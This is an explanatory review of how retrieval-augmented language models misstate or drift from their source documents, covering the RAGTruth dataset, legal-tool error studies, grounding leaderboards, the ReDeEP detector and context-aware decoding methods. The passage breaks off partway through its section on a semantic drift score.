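# Hallucination and Drift in Source-Grounded Text Generation: Causes, Detection and Correction

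## What grounded generation is and how often it still goes wrong

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Training stores a great deal of information in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Researchers call this information parametric knowledge. It is patchy and goes out of date. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds documents relevant to a request and adds them to the model's input so that the model can answer from them. Web-search assistants, research tools for lawyers and chatbots that answer from a company's manuals work this way.

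RAG reduces errors but does not eliminate them. Even with an accurate document in its input, a model sometimes writes a claim that the document contradicts or does not support. People often call this "hallucination", but they use that word for any false statement by a language model, even one made without a source document. "Grounding error" refers only to cases where the source is accurate and the answer departs from it. A related problem in long answers is drift, a fall in accuracy or relevance as the text goes on.

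### From question to answer

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that illustrates the whole process. A user asks how to prepare for an ultrasound, and a search program looks for relevant passages. Simple programs match keywords. More elaborate ones convert texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings, and pick the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Here the search returned three passages, one of them about the timing of scans in pregnancy.

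Next, software assembles the prompt, the full text that goes into the model. It contains the passages, the question and usually an instruction to state only what the passages support. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare adding retrieval to moving from a closed-book to an open-book setting. In their example, a model is asked for the year of a court decision. Without documents, it can only draw on memory, and it may give a plausible but wrong year if the case is obscure. With retrieval, the system looks up the case and gives the model the record along with the question.

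The model then writes its answer. According to the passage on timing, 3D ultrasounds are best performed between 20 and 32 weeks to get good pictures, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. But the model advised an appointment between 20 and 32 weeks "for the best pictures".

### Inside the model

Most explanations of such a mistake refer to the parts of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer adds its results to the list without wiping out what was there, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. In simplified form:

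stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. When the model has written "schedule the appointment between" and must produce a number next, each head assigns a weight to every earlier token, including those in the retrieved passages, and draws information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2025) uses the ultrasound answer to illustrate its theory that memory can crowd out a source. It focuses especially on copying heads, which carry a token forward more or less unchanged and are the obvious route by which "24" could get from the passage into the answer.

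Feed-forward layers process each token position separately, without drawing directly on other tokens. Sun and colleagues build on earlier research that treats these layers as the place where a model stores much of its parametric knowledge. Roughly, when a pattern in the residual stream matches a stored key, the layer adds the corresponding value to the stream.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers can also apply the final conversion to the stream after an earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens. It shows which tokens would score highest if the model stopped at that layer. Comparing the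 stream before and after a layer shows what that layer contributed.

No step in this procedure compares the draft with the source. The model combines contributions from the passages and from memory in the same sum, which gives some probability to "20" and some to "24". Both numbers are plausible in a sentence about pregnancy scans, and basic training does not aim to distinguish them. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2024) points out that next-token prediction encourages generally plausible text and does not directly optimise for factual accuracy.

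### Grounded is not the same as true

Every number in the faulty ultrasound answer occurs in the passage, but the answer wrongly attaches the wider range to the words "best pictures". The mistake is small, since the passage does recommend 20 to 32 weeks for good pictures, and a program that only looked for the numbers in the source would not catch it. Niu and colleagues' annotators still marked it as an evident conflict. That seems right, because someone who trusted the answer might book a scan at 21 weeks and miss the period the source recommends for the best pictures.

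Whether the source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. If the passage had been wrong about the weeks, an answer that repeated "24 to 30" would have been grounded but false. Magesh and colleagues found a real case in Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis. They asked it when the "undue burden" standard applies to abortion laws. The tool answered from a genuine court opinion that describes the standard, but the Supreme Court had abandoned that standard in 2022. Because the error came from an outdated document, it is not a grounding error in the strict sense, though it still matters to a lawyer.

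A claim can also be true without support from the source. Some answers in RAGTruth name a local officer whom the source does not mention, or say that a restaurant takes credit cards when the data contain nothing about payment. Niu and colleagues count such claims as hallucinations even where they may be true, because models often get details of this kind wrong and a model's memory may be out of date. They also tag these passages separately so that anyone with a more lenient standard can exclude them.

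The credit-card claim is an unsupported addition, whereas the ultrasound answer contradicts its source. Niu and colleagues keep the two apart and grade each as evident or subtle:

- An evident conflict is a plain clash, such as a wrong name or number.
- A subtle conflict replaces a term with one of different force, so that the meaning shifts.
- Evident baseless information is an invented detail.
- Subtle baseless information is an inference, sentiment or commonplace that goes beyond the source.

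Additions far outnumbered contradictions in their data, especially in answers to questions. The boundary between the two is partly a matter of convention. When a business record left a field such as outdoor seating blank, some models wrote that the restaurant had no outdoor seating. The annotators labeled this as baseless information and gave it its own tag.

An answer can also go wrong at retrieval, before the model starts writing. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal law, the tool relied on a document about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. Other errors arise in the writing. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a rival tool from Thomson Reuters, had the right passage when it described a dispute over property in the online game *Second Life*, but it reported that the court had recognised players' full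 intellectual property rights. In the passage, the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. Better search would not have prevented this error.

### The RAGTruth dataset and the measures of a detector

Much of the research on grounding errors uses the RAGTruth dataset. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a detection study from September 2026, still tests on it. Niu and colleagues built the dataset by giving 2,965 inputs to six models, which produced 17,790 answers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. The inputs cover three tasks. For 989 inputs, the models answer an everyday question using three retrieved passages. For another 1,033, they write an overview of a restaurant or nightlife business, based on structured data and up to three customer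 reviews. For the remaining 943, they summarize a news article.

Two annotators independently marked the exact words at fault in each answer, and a third person reviewed the answer if the two differed considerably. The annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained an error, but only 78.8% of the time on which words were at fault.

Researchers use such labels to test detectors, procedures that score an answer, sentence or word for the likelihood of a grounding error. Suppose someone runs a detector on 100 answers, 20 of them faulty, and it flags 25, of which 15 really are faulty. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of faulty answers that it catches, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The F1 score combines the two:

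F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it comes to about 67%. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, a very poor value for either quantity drags it down.

These figures don't transfer easily from one setting to another, because precision depends on the base rate, the share of answers that contain an error. If the same detector checks 1,000 answers and 40 are faulty, it should catch 30 of them. It wrongly flagged 10 of the 80 sound answers before, so it should now wrongly flag about 120 of the 960 sound ones. Precision would drop from 60% to 20%, even though the detector is the same.

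For this reason many papers report AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector scores a random faulty answer above a random sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two faulty answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and three sound ones score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the faulty answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC does not depend on the base rate or the threshold for raising a flag, but a user cannot work out from AUROC alone how many alarms will be false.

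Niu and colleagues' first results show the trade-off. When they prompted GPT-4-turbo to look for errors in answers to 450 held-out inputs, its recall was 97.9% but its precision was 46.9%, meaning that more than half of its alarms were false. Llama-2-13B, a far smaller model, did better overall after they trained it on the rest of the dataset, with 80.7% recall and 76.9% precision.

### How often the errors occur

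RAGTruth's own error rates are out of date, since all six models date from 2023. On the 450 held-out inputs, 9.3% of GPT-4's answers contained at least one error, compared with 51.8% for Llama-2-7B and 57.6% for Mistral-7B. Across the whole dataset, GPT-4's rate was higher, at 13.7% (406 of 2,965 answers), and the rate for all six models together was 43.1%.

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial legal research products between March and May 2024, when vendors were making large promises. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The team preregistered 202 legal queries, which kept them from choosing questions the tools were already known to fail, and graded the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of queries, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. All three did better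 than GPT-4 working without documents.

The 17 to 33% includes more than grounding errors, though people often quote it as a measure of them. It counts any response that was incorrect or cited a source that does not support it, so it also includes errors from bad retrieval and overruled cases. The team also recorded what contributed to each hallucination. The category closest to misreading a retrieved source is "reasoning error", which contributed to 28% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, 49% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 61% of those from Westlaw. Multiplying these shares by each tool's hallucination rate gives roughly 5%, 8% and 20% of queries. These estimates are rough because the causes overlap and the researchers could not see exactly which text each tool had passed to its model.

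For newer models, the main evidence comes from public leaderboards. Google DeepMind (2024) launched the FACTS Grounding benchmark with 1,719 examples. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, an instruction to rely only on that document, and a request that calls for a long answer. Other language models judge the answers. An answer fails if it contains even one ungrounded claim or is too vague to meet the request, so some failed answers are grounded but unhelpful.

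*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for a second version of the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%. OpenAI's o3, which does well on many other tests, scored 36.2%. In March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (The Aggregate Digest, 2026). That is a small gain on the earlier best, and nearly a quarter of its answers still failed.

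Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when summarizing articles. The newer edition uses more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage and to infer nothing. Vectara's own classifier, HHEM, scores each summary between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Many larger and more capable models did worse, including Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6%.

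Vectara also hosts a leaderboard with a different judge. FaithJudge, which *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces, is a language model that judges an answer with labelled examples to hand: errors that people have already found in other models' work on the same article. It covers answers to queries as well as summaries. The rates in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) run from about 6% to about 21%. Few models appear on all the lists, but those on more than one show how far apart the results can be:

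| Model | FACTS Grounding, second version: answers that pass (Cheng and colleagues) | Newer summary leaderboard: summaries with an error (Vectara) | FaithJudge: answers with an error (*EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | – | 6.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | – | 6.26% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | over 10% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 13.6% | – |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | over 10% | – |
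| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | – | 11.94% |

### Why the rates differ so much

Error rates depend partly on the task. In RAGTruth, with the same annotators and the same rules, GPT-4 made errors in about 5% of its answers to questions, 8% of its news summaries and 28% of its descriptions of businesses. Niu and colleagues attribute many of the errors in the business descriptions to inconsistent handling of structured data, especially times and attributes. The difficulty of the source also matters. About half of Vectara's articles are dense material such as an electronics reference manual, and error rates on these were consistently higher than on simple articles. Error rates also tended to rise with the length of the article.

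Longer answers are also more likely to fail because most of these tests count an answer as faulty if it contains even one error. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1% per claim, an answer with five claims fails about 5% of the time and an answer with thirty claims about 26% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, since one may lead to another, but longer answers should still fail more often. Magesh and colleagues partly attribute Westlaw's poor result to the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

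Evaluations also differ in how they count refusals. Vectara leaves them out of the error rate, while FACTS Grounding treats an evasive reply as a failure. The legal study keeps them in the denominator, which lowers the measured hallucination rate of a tool that seldom gives a full answer. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to 62% of queries. It hallucinated on 17% of all queries, all of them among the 38% it answered completely, so nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

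Scores also seem to depend on which models judge the answers. FACTS Grounding allows a nearly controlled comparison, because Cheng and colleagues kept the original prompts for the second version and changed only the judge models and their instructions. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, which tracks scores on the original version, lists a preview release of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%. Under the new judges, the two models scored 74.2% and 69.9%. Some of the drop may come from differences between releases of the models. Still, changing the judges seems able to move a score by more than the gap between most neighbouring models on the list. The new judges agreed better with human raters than the old ones did on a sample of 320 answers, though far from perfectly.

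The recent figures do not establish that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, are less faithful to their sources. Vectara found that four of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, had error rates above 10%, well above those of several small, simple models. Other leaderboards do not show the same pattern. With FaithJudge as the judge, a release of DeepSeek-R1 had an error rate of 9.78%, clearly better than the 15.85% of GPT-4o, which does not reason in this way. On FACTS Grounding, reasoning models rank both first (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and last (OpenAI's o4 mini, with 29.3%). Vectara also compared different models from different companies, so its results cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the models' other differences. A fairer test would run one model on the same articles with reasoning switched on and then off.

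## The view that the model's memory overrides the source

The most fully developed explanation of grounding errors is that a model's memory overrides its source. What a model learned about a subject during training may contradict the document it is answering from, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. On this view, a model can have the right document in its input and still write an answer based on its training.

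In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) describe a case in which a model's memory overrode its source. They gave a model from Meta's LLaMA series a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, then asked how many times Argentina had won. The model answered "Two", which they attributed partly to outdated training data.

Longpre and colleagues built a larger test, NQ-Swap, from real questions with supporting documents. They replaced the correct name in each document with a random one, so that the document would very likely disagree with the model's memory. A model that follows the document should give the new name. LLaMA-30B did so for only 9.6% of the questions. In another test, MemoTrap, the model has to finish a proverb with an unfamiliar word, for example by ending "Better late than" with "early". LLaMA-30B did this 25.8% of the time.

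The altered documents in NQ-Swap are false, so these failures are not grounding errors in the strict sense. Conflict between the model's memory and the documents also cannot explain all of them, because LLaMA-30B gave the expected answer for only 23.8% of questions when the documents were unaltered. But that share fell to 9.6% with the altered documents, and interference from memory is the obvious explanation for such a large drop.

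Such interference is plausible because attention heads and feed-forward layers add their outputs to the same running total, so a large contribution from memory can outweigh one from the source. Sun and colleagues tried to measure the two contributions separately and based their detector, ReDeEP, on the result.

### A score for the source and a score for memory

The team ran Llama2-7B over the training portion of RAGTruth and calculated two quantities for every token of an answer.

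The External Context Score is meant to capture how much the model uses the source. For each attention head, the researchers took the 10% of source tokens with the highest weights and averaged their vectors, the lists of numbers that represent them at the model's last layer. They then compared this average, *e*, with the last-layer vector of the answer token, *x*:

External Context Score = (*e* · *x*) / (‖*e*‖ × ‖*x*‖)

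This is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score can be low because the head attended to the wrong part of the source, or because it attended to the right part but had little effect on the word the model produced.

The Parametric Knowledge Score is meant to capture how much a feed-forward layer adds from memory. Here the researchers used the logit lens to read off the model's next-token probabilities just before the layer and just after it, and measured the distance between the two sets:

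Parametric Knowledge Score = JSD(*P* before the layer, *P* after the layer)

JSD stands for Jensen-Shannon divergence. To calculate it, one averages the two distributions *P* and *Q* to get *M*, and then works out how far each is from that average:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a layer lowers the probability of "30" from 0.45 to 0.20 and raises that of "32" from 0.55 to 0.80, the divergence is about 0.05.

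Averaging over all the tokens gives each answer one External Context Score per head and one Parametric Knowledge Score per layer.

### The evidence from Llama2-7B

In 1,006 of Llama2-7B's 1,024 attention heads, the External Context Score was higher on average for sound answers than for faulty ones. The heads whose scores tracked errors most closely also tended to be copying heads, though the correlation was moderate (0.41 or 0.46, depending on the measure). The Parametric Knowledge Score was instead higher for faulty answers, especially in the later layers. Sun and colleagues call the later layers most strongly linked to errors "Knowledge FFNs" (knowledge feed-forward layers).

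This correlation might have some other cause, so the team also interfered with the model directly. They measured the probability the model assigned to error-free answers before and after each change. First they replaced the attention scores of the 32 leading copying heads with random noise and, as a control, did the same to the nearest other heads in the same layers. Then they multiplied the output of the five leading knowledge layers by ten and compared the effect with that of amplifying neighbouring layers. Both changes lowered the probability of the correct answers much more than their controls did.

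This is good evidence that copying heads help the model reproduce source material, and that greatly increasing the output of the later feed-forward layers can disrupt this. It is weaker evidence about how ordinary errors begin. A tenfold increase is presumably far outside what happens in normal use, and breaking a part shows that the model needs it, not that the part failed when ordinary errors occurred.

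A further experiment removed feed-forward layers entirely. On a sample from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, a measure of bias towards memorised answers was 5.1% before any removal. It fell to 1.2% without the last layer's feed-forward part, 2.2% without the sixteenth's and 3.3% without the first's. These results support the idea that the bias comes from feed-forward layers. They are weaker evidence that it comes mainly from the later ones, since removing the first also reduced it.

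### Information that the model attends to and then loses

Sun and colleagues found that the model usually attends to the relevant part of the document even when it makes an error, although the phrase "memory overrides the source" suggests that it ignores the document. They split the source documents into passages and identified the one that received the most attention while Llama2-7B was writing a faulty phrase. GPT-4o judged that this passage exposed the error in 77.5% of cases. In those cases, the information was lost somewhere between that attention and the output.

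A second check compared the attended passages with correct answers that other models had given to the same questions, and 65.2% of the passages contained relevant information. The researchers left out cases with above-average Parametric Knowledge Scores to limit the influence of memory. The result therefore means that a model can lose what it attended to even when its feed-forward layers are not unusually active. The researchers suggest that other attention heads may be suppressing the copied material. If so, memory explains only part of the problem, and the loss of attended information needs a separate explanation.

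Conflict does not always lead to an error either. Asked how many grams of lunar samples China's Chang'e-6 mission brought back, Llama2-70B correctly gave the retrieved document's figure, 1,935.3, although it had 1,731 in memory. In the ultrasound example from the previous section, the model's memory had 24 to 32 weeks as the range for the best pictures. Sun and colleagues present the faulty answer, 20 to 32, as a case of conflict with memory, but that is the source's range for good pictures, not the range in memory. Memory may have made the model more likely to choose it, since the remembered range also ends at 32, but mixing up two ranges in the passage would produce the same answer.

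On questions that the model could answer correctly without a document, the copying heads scored higher than on faulty answers, and the knowledge layers scored lower. The theory predicts this, because the model's memory cannot override a source that it matches. But the same result would appear if questions with familiar answers were simply easier.

### The ReDeEP detector

ReDeEP turns the two scores into a detector by subtracting one from the other:

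error score = α × (sum of Parametric Knowledge Scores) − β × (sum of External Context Scores)

The sums run over selected layers and heads, and the detector averages the result over the tokens of the answer. A high value suggests that the model relied heavily on memory and made little use of the source. Sun and colleagues describe this as regression, although they fixed α at 1 and searched for the best β between 0 and 2. A second version works on chunks of text. For each chunk of the answer, it finds the source chunk that received the most attention and compares the two using a separate embedding model.

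These are the AUROC values they report on RAGTruth and on Dolly (AC), a smaller collection of summarization, question-answering and information-extraction tasks with accurate sources:

| Model that wrote the answers | RAGTruth, by token | RAGTruth, by chunk | Dolly (AC), by token | Dolly (AC), by chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
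| Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The detector's lead over other methods on RAGTruth was small. The best of the other methods reached 0.73 for Llama2-7B and 0.81 for Llama2-13B. But the detector takes only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per answer, while the slowest other method, which calls an outside model, took 8.8 seconds for Llama2-7B.

Tests that leave out one score are more informative about the theory. On RAGTruth, the token version reached 0.72 for Llama2-7B with the External Context Score alone. Adding the Parametric Knowledge Score raised the result by only about 0.01 for both Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B. In the chunk version, the gains were larger, at 0.04 and 0.10 respectively. The Parametric Knowledge Score helps, but nearly all of the token version's success comes from the External Context Score.

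A more serious objection concerns RAGTruth's mixture of tasks. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that 86% of Llama2-7B's business descriptions contain errors, compared with about half of its other answers. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else reached an AUROC of 0.71, nearly as high as ReDeEP's. When they scored the tasks separately, the token version of ReDeEP scored 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on news summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions, below the 0.50 expected from guessing. They also tuned the detector for Llama3-8B on RAGTruth and ran it on Dolly, where it scored 0.50.

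The objection may also apply to the figure of 1,006 heads. The comparison behind it also seems to have pooled the three tasks, so the faulty group would contain more descriptions of structured data. Some of the difference in scores could reflect the type of document.

*LUMINA* (2025), which proposes a rival detector, points out that the earlier work linked such scores to errors without checking that they reflect the model's use of the source and of its memory. The Parametric Knowledge Score measures how much a feed-forward layer changed the prediction but not in which direction, so a layer that made "30" more probable after attention had supplied it would also get a high score.

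### Whether later work finds the same pattern

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on another model, Alibaba's very small Qwen3-0.6b. They used questions about the financial reports of large American companies. An error-detection program and two language models labelled the answers, and the team kept the 1,852 examples where at least one of those two models agreed with the program.

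Both main patterns reappeared. Every attention head had a higher External Context Score on sound answers, and the later feed-forward layers had higher Parametric Knowledge Scores on faulty ones. Because these results come from a single task, they help address the worry about RAGTruth's mixture of tasks. But the link with copying heads did not reappear, so that part of the theory may be specific to the Llama models. The labels are also automatic, so the analysis would leave out errors that the labelling programs tend to miss.

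Tan and colleagues then trained a classifier on the two sets of scores. It reached an F1 of 74.7% on Qwen's answers, with high recall (89.8%) and modest precision (63.9%). GPT-5 reached an F1 of 84.4% when asked directly whether each answer was faithful.

They also used Qwen's internal scores to judge answers written by a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, and got an F1 of 75.4%. This is useful in practice, but odd if the scores are supposed to show memory overriding a source, because Qwen's layers contain no record of what GPT-4.1 mini drew from its own memory. A simpler explanation is that the scores partly measure how well an answer matches the source, whichever model wrote it. The chunk method makes this likely, because its External Context Score directly compares two pieces of text.

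*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026), a study of citations, gives stronger evidence against the theory. Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, wrote long reports from up to 15 documents and cited a document for each sentence. The researchers examined the models' activity as they wrote each citation number. If memory mainly does harm, the feed-forward layers should be more active when the citation is wrong, but in both models they were more active when it was right. *FACTUM* suggests that memory can corroborate what the model finds in the source.

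When Dassen and colleagues rebuilt ReDeEP's two scores for this task, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model and classifier. Their own four scores reached 0.74 at best. Both teams' results can be correct, because citing the wrong document is a different error from misstating its contents, and Dassen's team measured the size of a layer's output while Sun's team measured the change in predicted words. But together the results rule out treating strong feed-forward activity as a general sign of error.

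### Context-aware decoding

If memory pulls the answer away from the source, one remedy is to estimate the pull and subtract it. Shi and colleagues do this with context-aware decoding (CAD). Decoding is the step in which software turns the model's probabilities into a choice of token. CAD runs the model twice at each step, once with the source *c* and the question *x*, and once with the question alone. It then gives every candidate token *y* a new weight:

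weight of *y* = p(*y* | *c*, *x*)^(1+*a*) / p(*y* | *x*)^*a*

Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights turns them back into probabilities. Setting *a* to 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values increasingly favour tokens that the source has made more probable.

Take the ultrasound question again, with invented probabilities. The model has written "the best pictures are between 24 and". With the source, "30" has a probability of 0.45 and "32" has 0.55, so ordinary decoding would most likely produce the wrong number. Without the source, "30" has 0.20 and "32" has 0.80. At *a* = 1 the weights are:

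- "30": 0.45² / 0.20 ≈ 1.01
- "32": 0.55² / 0.80 ≈ 0.38

The probability of "30" is now 1.01 / (1.01 + 0.38), or about 0.73. The source had raised it from 0.20 to 0.45, which still left "30" slightly less likely than the alternative, and CAD amplifies that increase.

The method needs no extra training. In the first tests, it raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap, from 25.8% to 50.6% on MemoTrap, and from 23.8% to 34.0% on the unaltered questions. For summaries of news articles, an automatic factual-consistency score rose from 76.8 to 87.8. Among Meta's OPT models, larger ones gained more on the conflict tasks, which Shi and colleagues took as a sign that larger models may rely more on memory. Models that already followed instructions well gained less. The 11-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5, an instruction-trained model from Google, went from 73.0% to 77.1% on NQ-Swap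 and lost three points on the unaltered questions.

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that CAD's second run doubles the computation. CAD also requires the model's full probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

### When subtracting memory does harm

CAD's larger drawback is reduced accuracy. Besides facts that might clash with a document, a model's weights contain grammar, arithmetic and the background needed to understand the document. CAD penalises any token that the model would have favoured without the source, whatever the reason.

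*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on questions that require arithmetic with figures in a table. With CAD instead of ordinary decoding, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 48.6% for Llama3-70B and from 52.2% to 26.6% for Llama3-8B.

They also built a counterpart to NQ-Swap in which the document always agrees with the model. To make it, they asked Llama3-70B each question and put its own answer into the document. Their remedy, AdaCAD, keeps CAD's formula but sets the strength *a* afresh at every token. It equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the probabilities with and without the source, so a sharp disagreement produces a strong correction and near-agreement almost none. Llama3-70B scored as follows:

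| Decoding method | Source conflicts with memory | Source agrees with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| CAD, *a* = 1 | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

AdaCAD avoids most of the damage but gives up more than half of the benefit, because a mild conflict can produce a wrong number without triggering much correction. In the ultrasound example, the probabilities are the same as in the earlier divergence calculation, so *a* is about 0.05. That raises the probability of "30" only from 0.45 to about 0.47, and "32" remains more likely. For long texts, Wang and colleagues set a minimum strength of 0.3, because the divergence tends to be low near the start. With that minimum, "30" would be slightly more likely than "32", at about 0.54. They report better summaries with this version.

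AdaCAD beat ordinary decoding by an average of 2.4 points across six question-answering datasets and four models. Nearly all of this gain comes from NQ-Swap, where every document is designed to contradict the correct answer. Averaged over the other five datasets, AdaCAD was within one point of ordinary decoding for each of the four models. If the models' memory often overrode accurate sources in those five datasets, a method aimed at this problem would probably have gained more.

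CAD did worse in later tests. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first asked four models a set of questions without documents to find out which answers they had in memory, then supplied correct documents for the questions each model had got wrong. CAD is meant for this situation, yet it was less accurate than ordinary decoding in all four models. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 25.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59.5% to 21.8% for Llama3-8B. AdaCAD did much less harm, at 81.3% and 51.5%, but did not improve on ordinary decoding either.

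Many of the failures involved the form of the answer. Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B correctly answered Sudan but then went on copying from the document, which counted as wrong because the test required an exact match. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too soon and wrote "Greenland" for "Greenland shark". Mistral-7B sometimes produced strings of underscores. Jiang and colleagues trace these errors to CAD's formula, which exaggerates every difference between the two runs. If the source makes the model slightly more likely to continue than to stop, CAD makes it much more likely to continue.

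With ordinary decoding, three of the four models gave the document's answer for 87% to 91% of the questions on which their memory was wrong. When the researchers supplied false documents for questions that the models could answer from memory, the models kept the right answer at most about 5% of the time. At least for short questions with clear evidence, these models nearly always followed the source over their memory. Memory may interfere more when answers are long or documents are complicated.

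Contrastive methods can make a model abandon an answer even when its memory and the source agree on it. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model could answer "Michael Gambon" from memory, and the document also named him, but CAD and AdaCAD both produced "Richard Harris", the first actor. This can happen because the formula weights an answer by how much the document changes its probability. Suppose that a document lowers the shared answer from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises a rival from 0.02 to 0.25. Ordinary decoding still favours the shared answer, but CAD with *a* = 1 gives the rival almost eight times as much weight.

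Tao and Agrawal propose choosing between a run with the source and a run without it where possible. The software uses the run without the source if the two runs give similar probabilities and the model is confident without the source. Otherwise it uses the run with the source, unless that run is uncertain, in which case it combines the two with a contrastive method. They found that combining them was rarely necessary.

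### Adjusting the model's parts

CAD changes only the final probabilities. Sun and colleagues tried to correct the problem inside the model with AARF, short for "Add Attention Reduce FFN". While the model writes, AARF calculates ReDeEP's error score for each token. If the score is above a threshold, AARF multiplies the output of the copying heads by a number greater than 1 and the output of the knowledge layers by a number below 1. On RAGTruth, the best multipliers were 5 for the copying heads and 0.2 for the knowledge layers.

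GPT-4o compared the truthfulness of answers with and without AARF's adjustment. For Llama2-7B on RAGTruth, AARF won 155 comparisons, tied 185 and lost 110. For Llama3-8B, it won 170, tied 183 and lost 97. AARF helped more often than it hurt, but it made the answer less truthful in roughly a quarter of Llama2-7B's cases. The comparison gives no error rate, so it is unclear how many grounding errors AARF removed.

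Two other methods build on the same idea. *ParamMute* (2025) links unfaithful answers to the share of active units in the feed-forward layers and suppresses the layers most involved. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) found that a linear boundary separates the model's internal states when source and memory conflict from its states when they agree. Its method, ProbeRAG, uses this boundary to detect conflicts before adjusting attention towards the source. That seems safer than damping the feed-forward layers whenever they are active, because those layers were more active for correct citations in Dassen's experiments.

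## The view that the source loses its hold as the text grows

The tests in which models nearly always followed their documents used short questions. Long answers may also go wrong because the model starts out guided by its source but depends on it less and less as the answer grows.

Longer answers are more likely to contain an error even if the error rate stays constant. At a rate of 2% per claim, only 36% of 50-claim answers contain no error. Drift means that the error rate rises as the text grows. To show drift, researchers have to record where the errors occur in a text as well as how many there are.

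### A score for drift

In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) had Meta's LLaMa2-70B write 500 biographies in the style of Wikipedia. They split each biography into single facts, about 44 on average, and checked them with FActScore, an automatic procedure that compares each fact with a reference source. Then they measured how cleanly the correct facts came before the wrong ones. For a text with *N* facts, they considered each point *k* at which one could cut it in two:

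score at *k* = ½ × (share of the first *k* facts that are correct + share of the other *N* − *k* facts that are wrong)

The semantic drift score is the highest value that any cut gives, and the drift point is where that cut falls. A text scores 1 if all its correct facts come before its wrong ones.

Suppose a biography has ten facts, and the second, seventh, eighth and ninth are wrong. If we cut the list after the sixth fact, five of the six facts before the cut are correct (0.83) and three of the four after it are wrong (0.75). The average of the two, 0.79, is the cut's score. No other cut scores higher, so the drift point is after the sixth fact.

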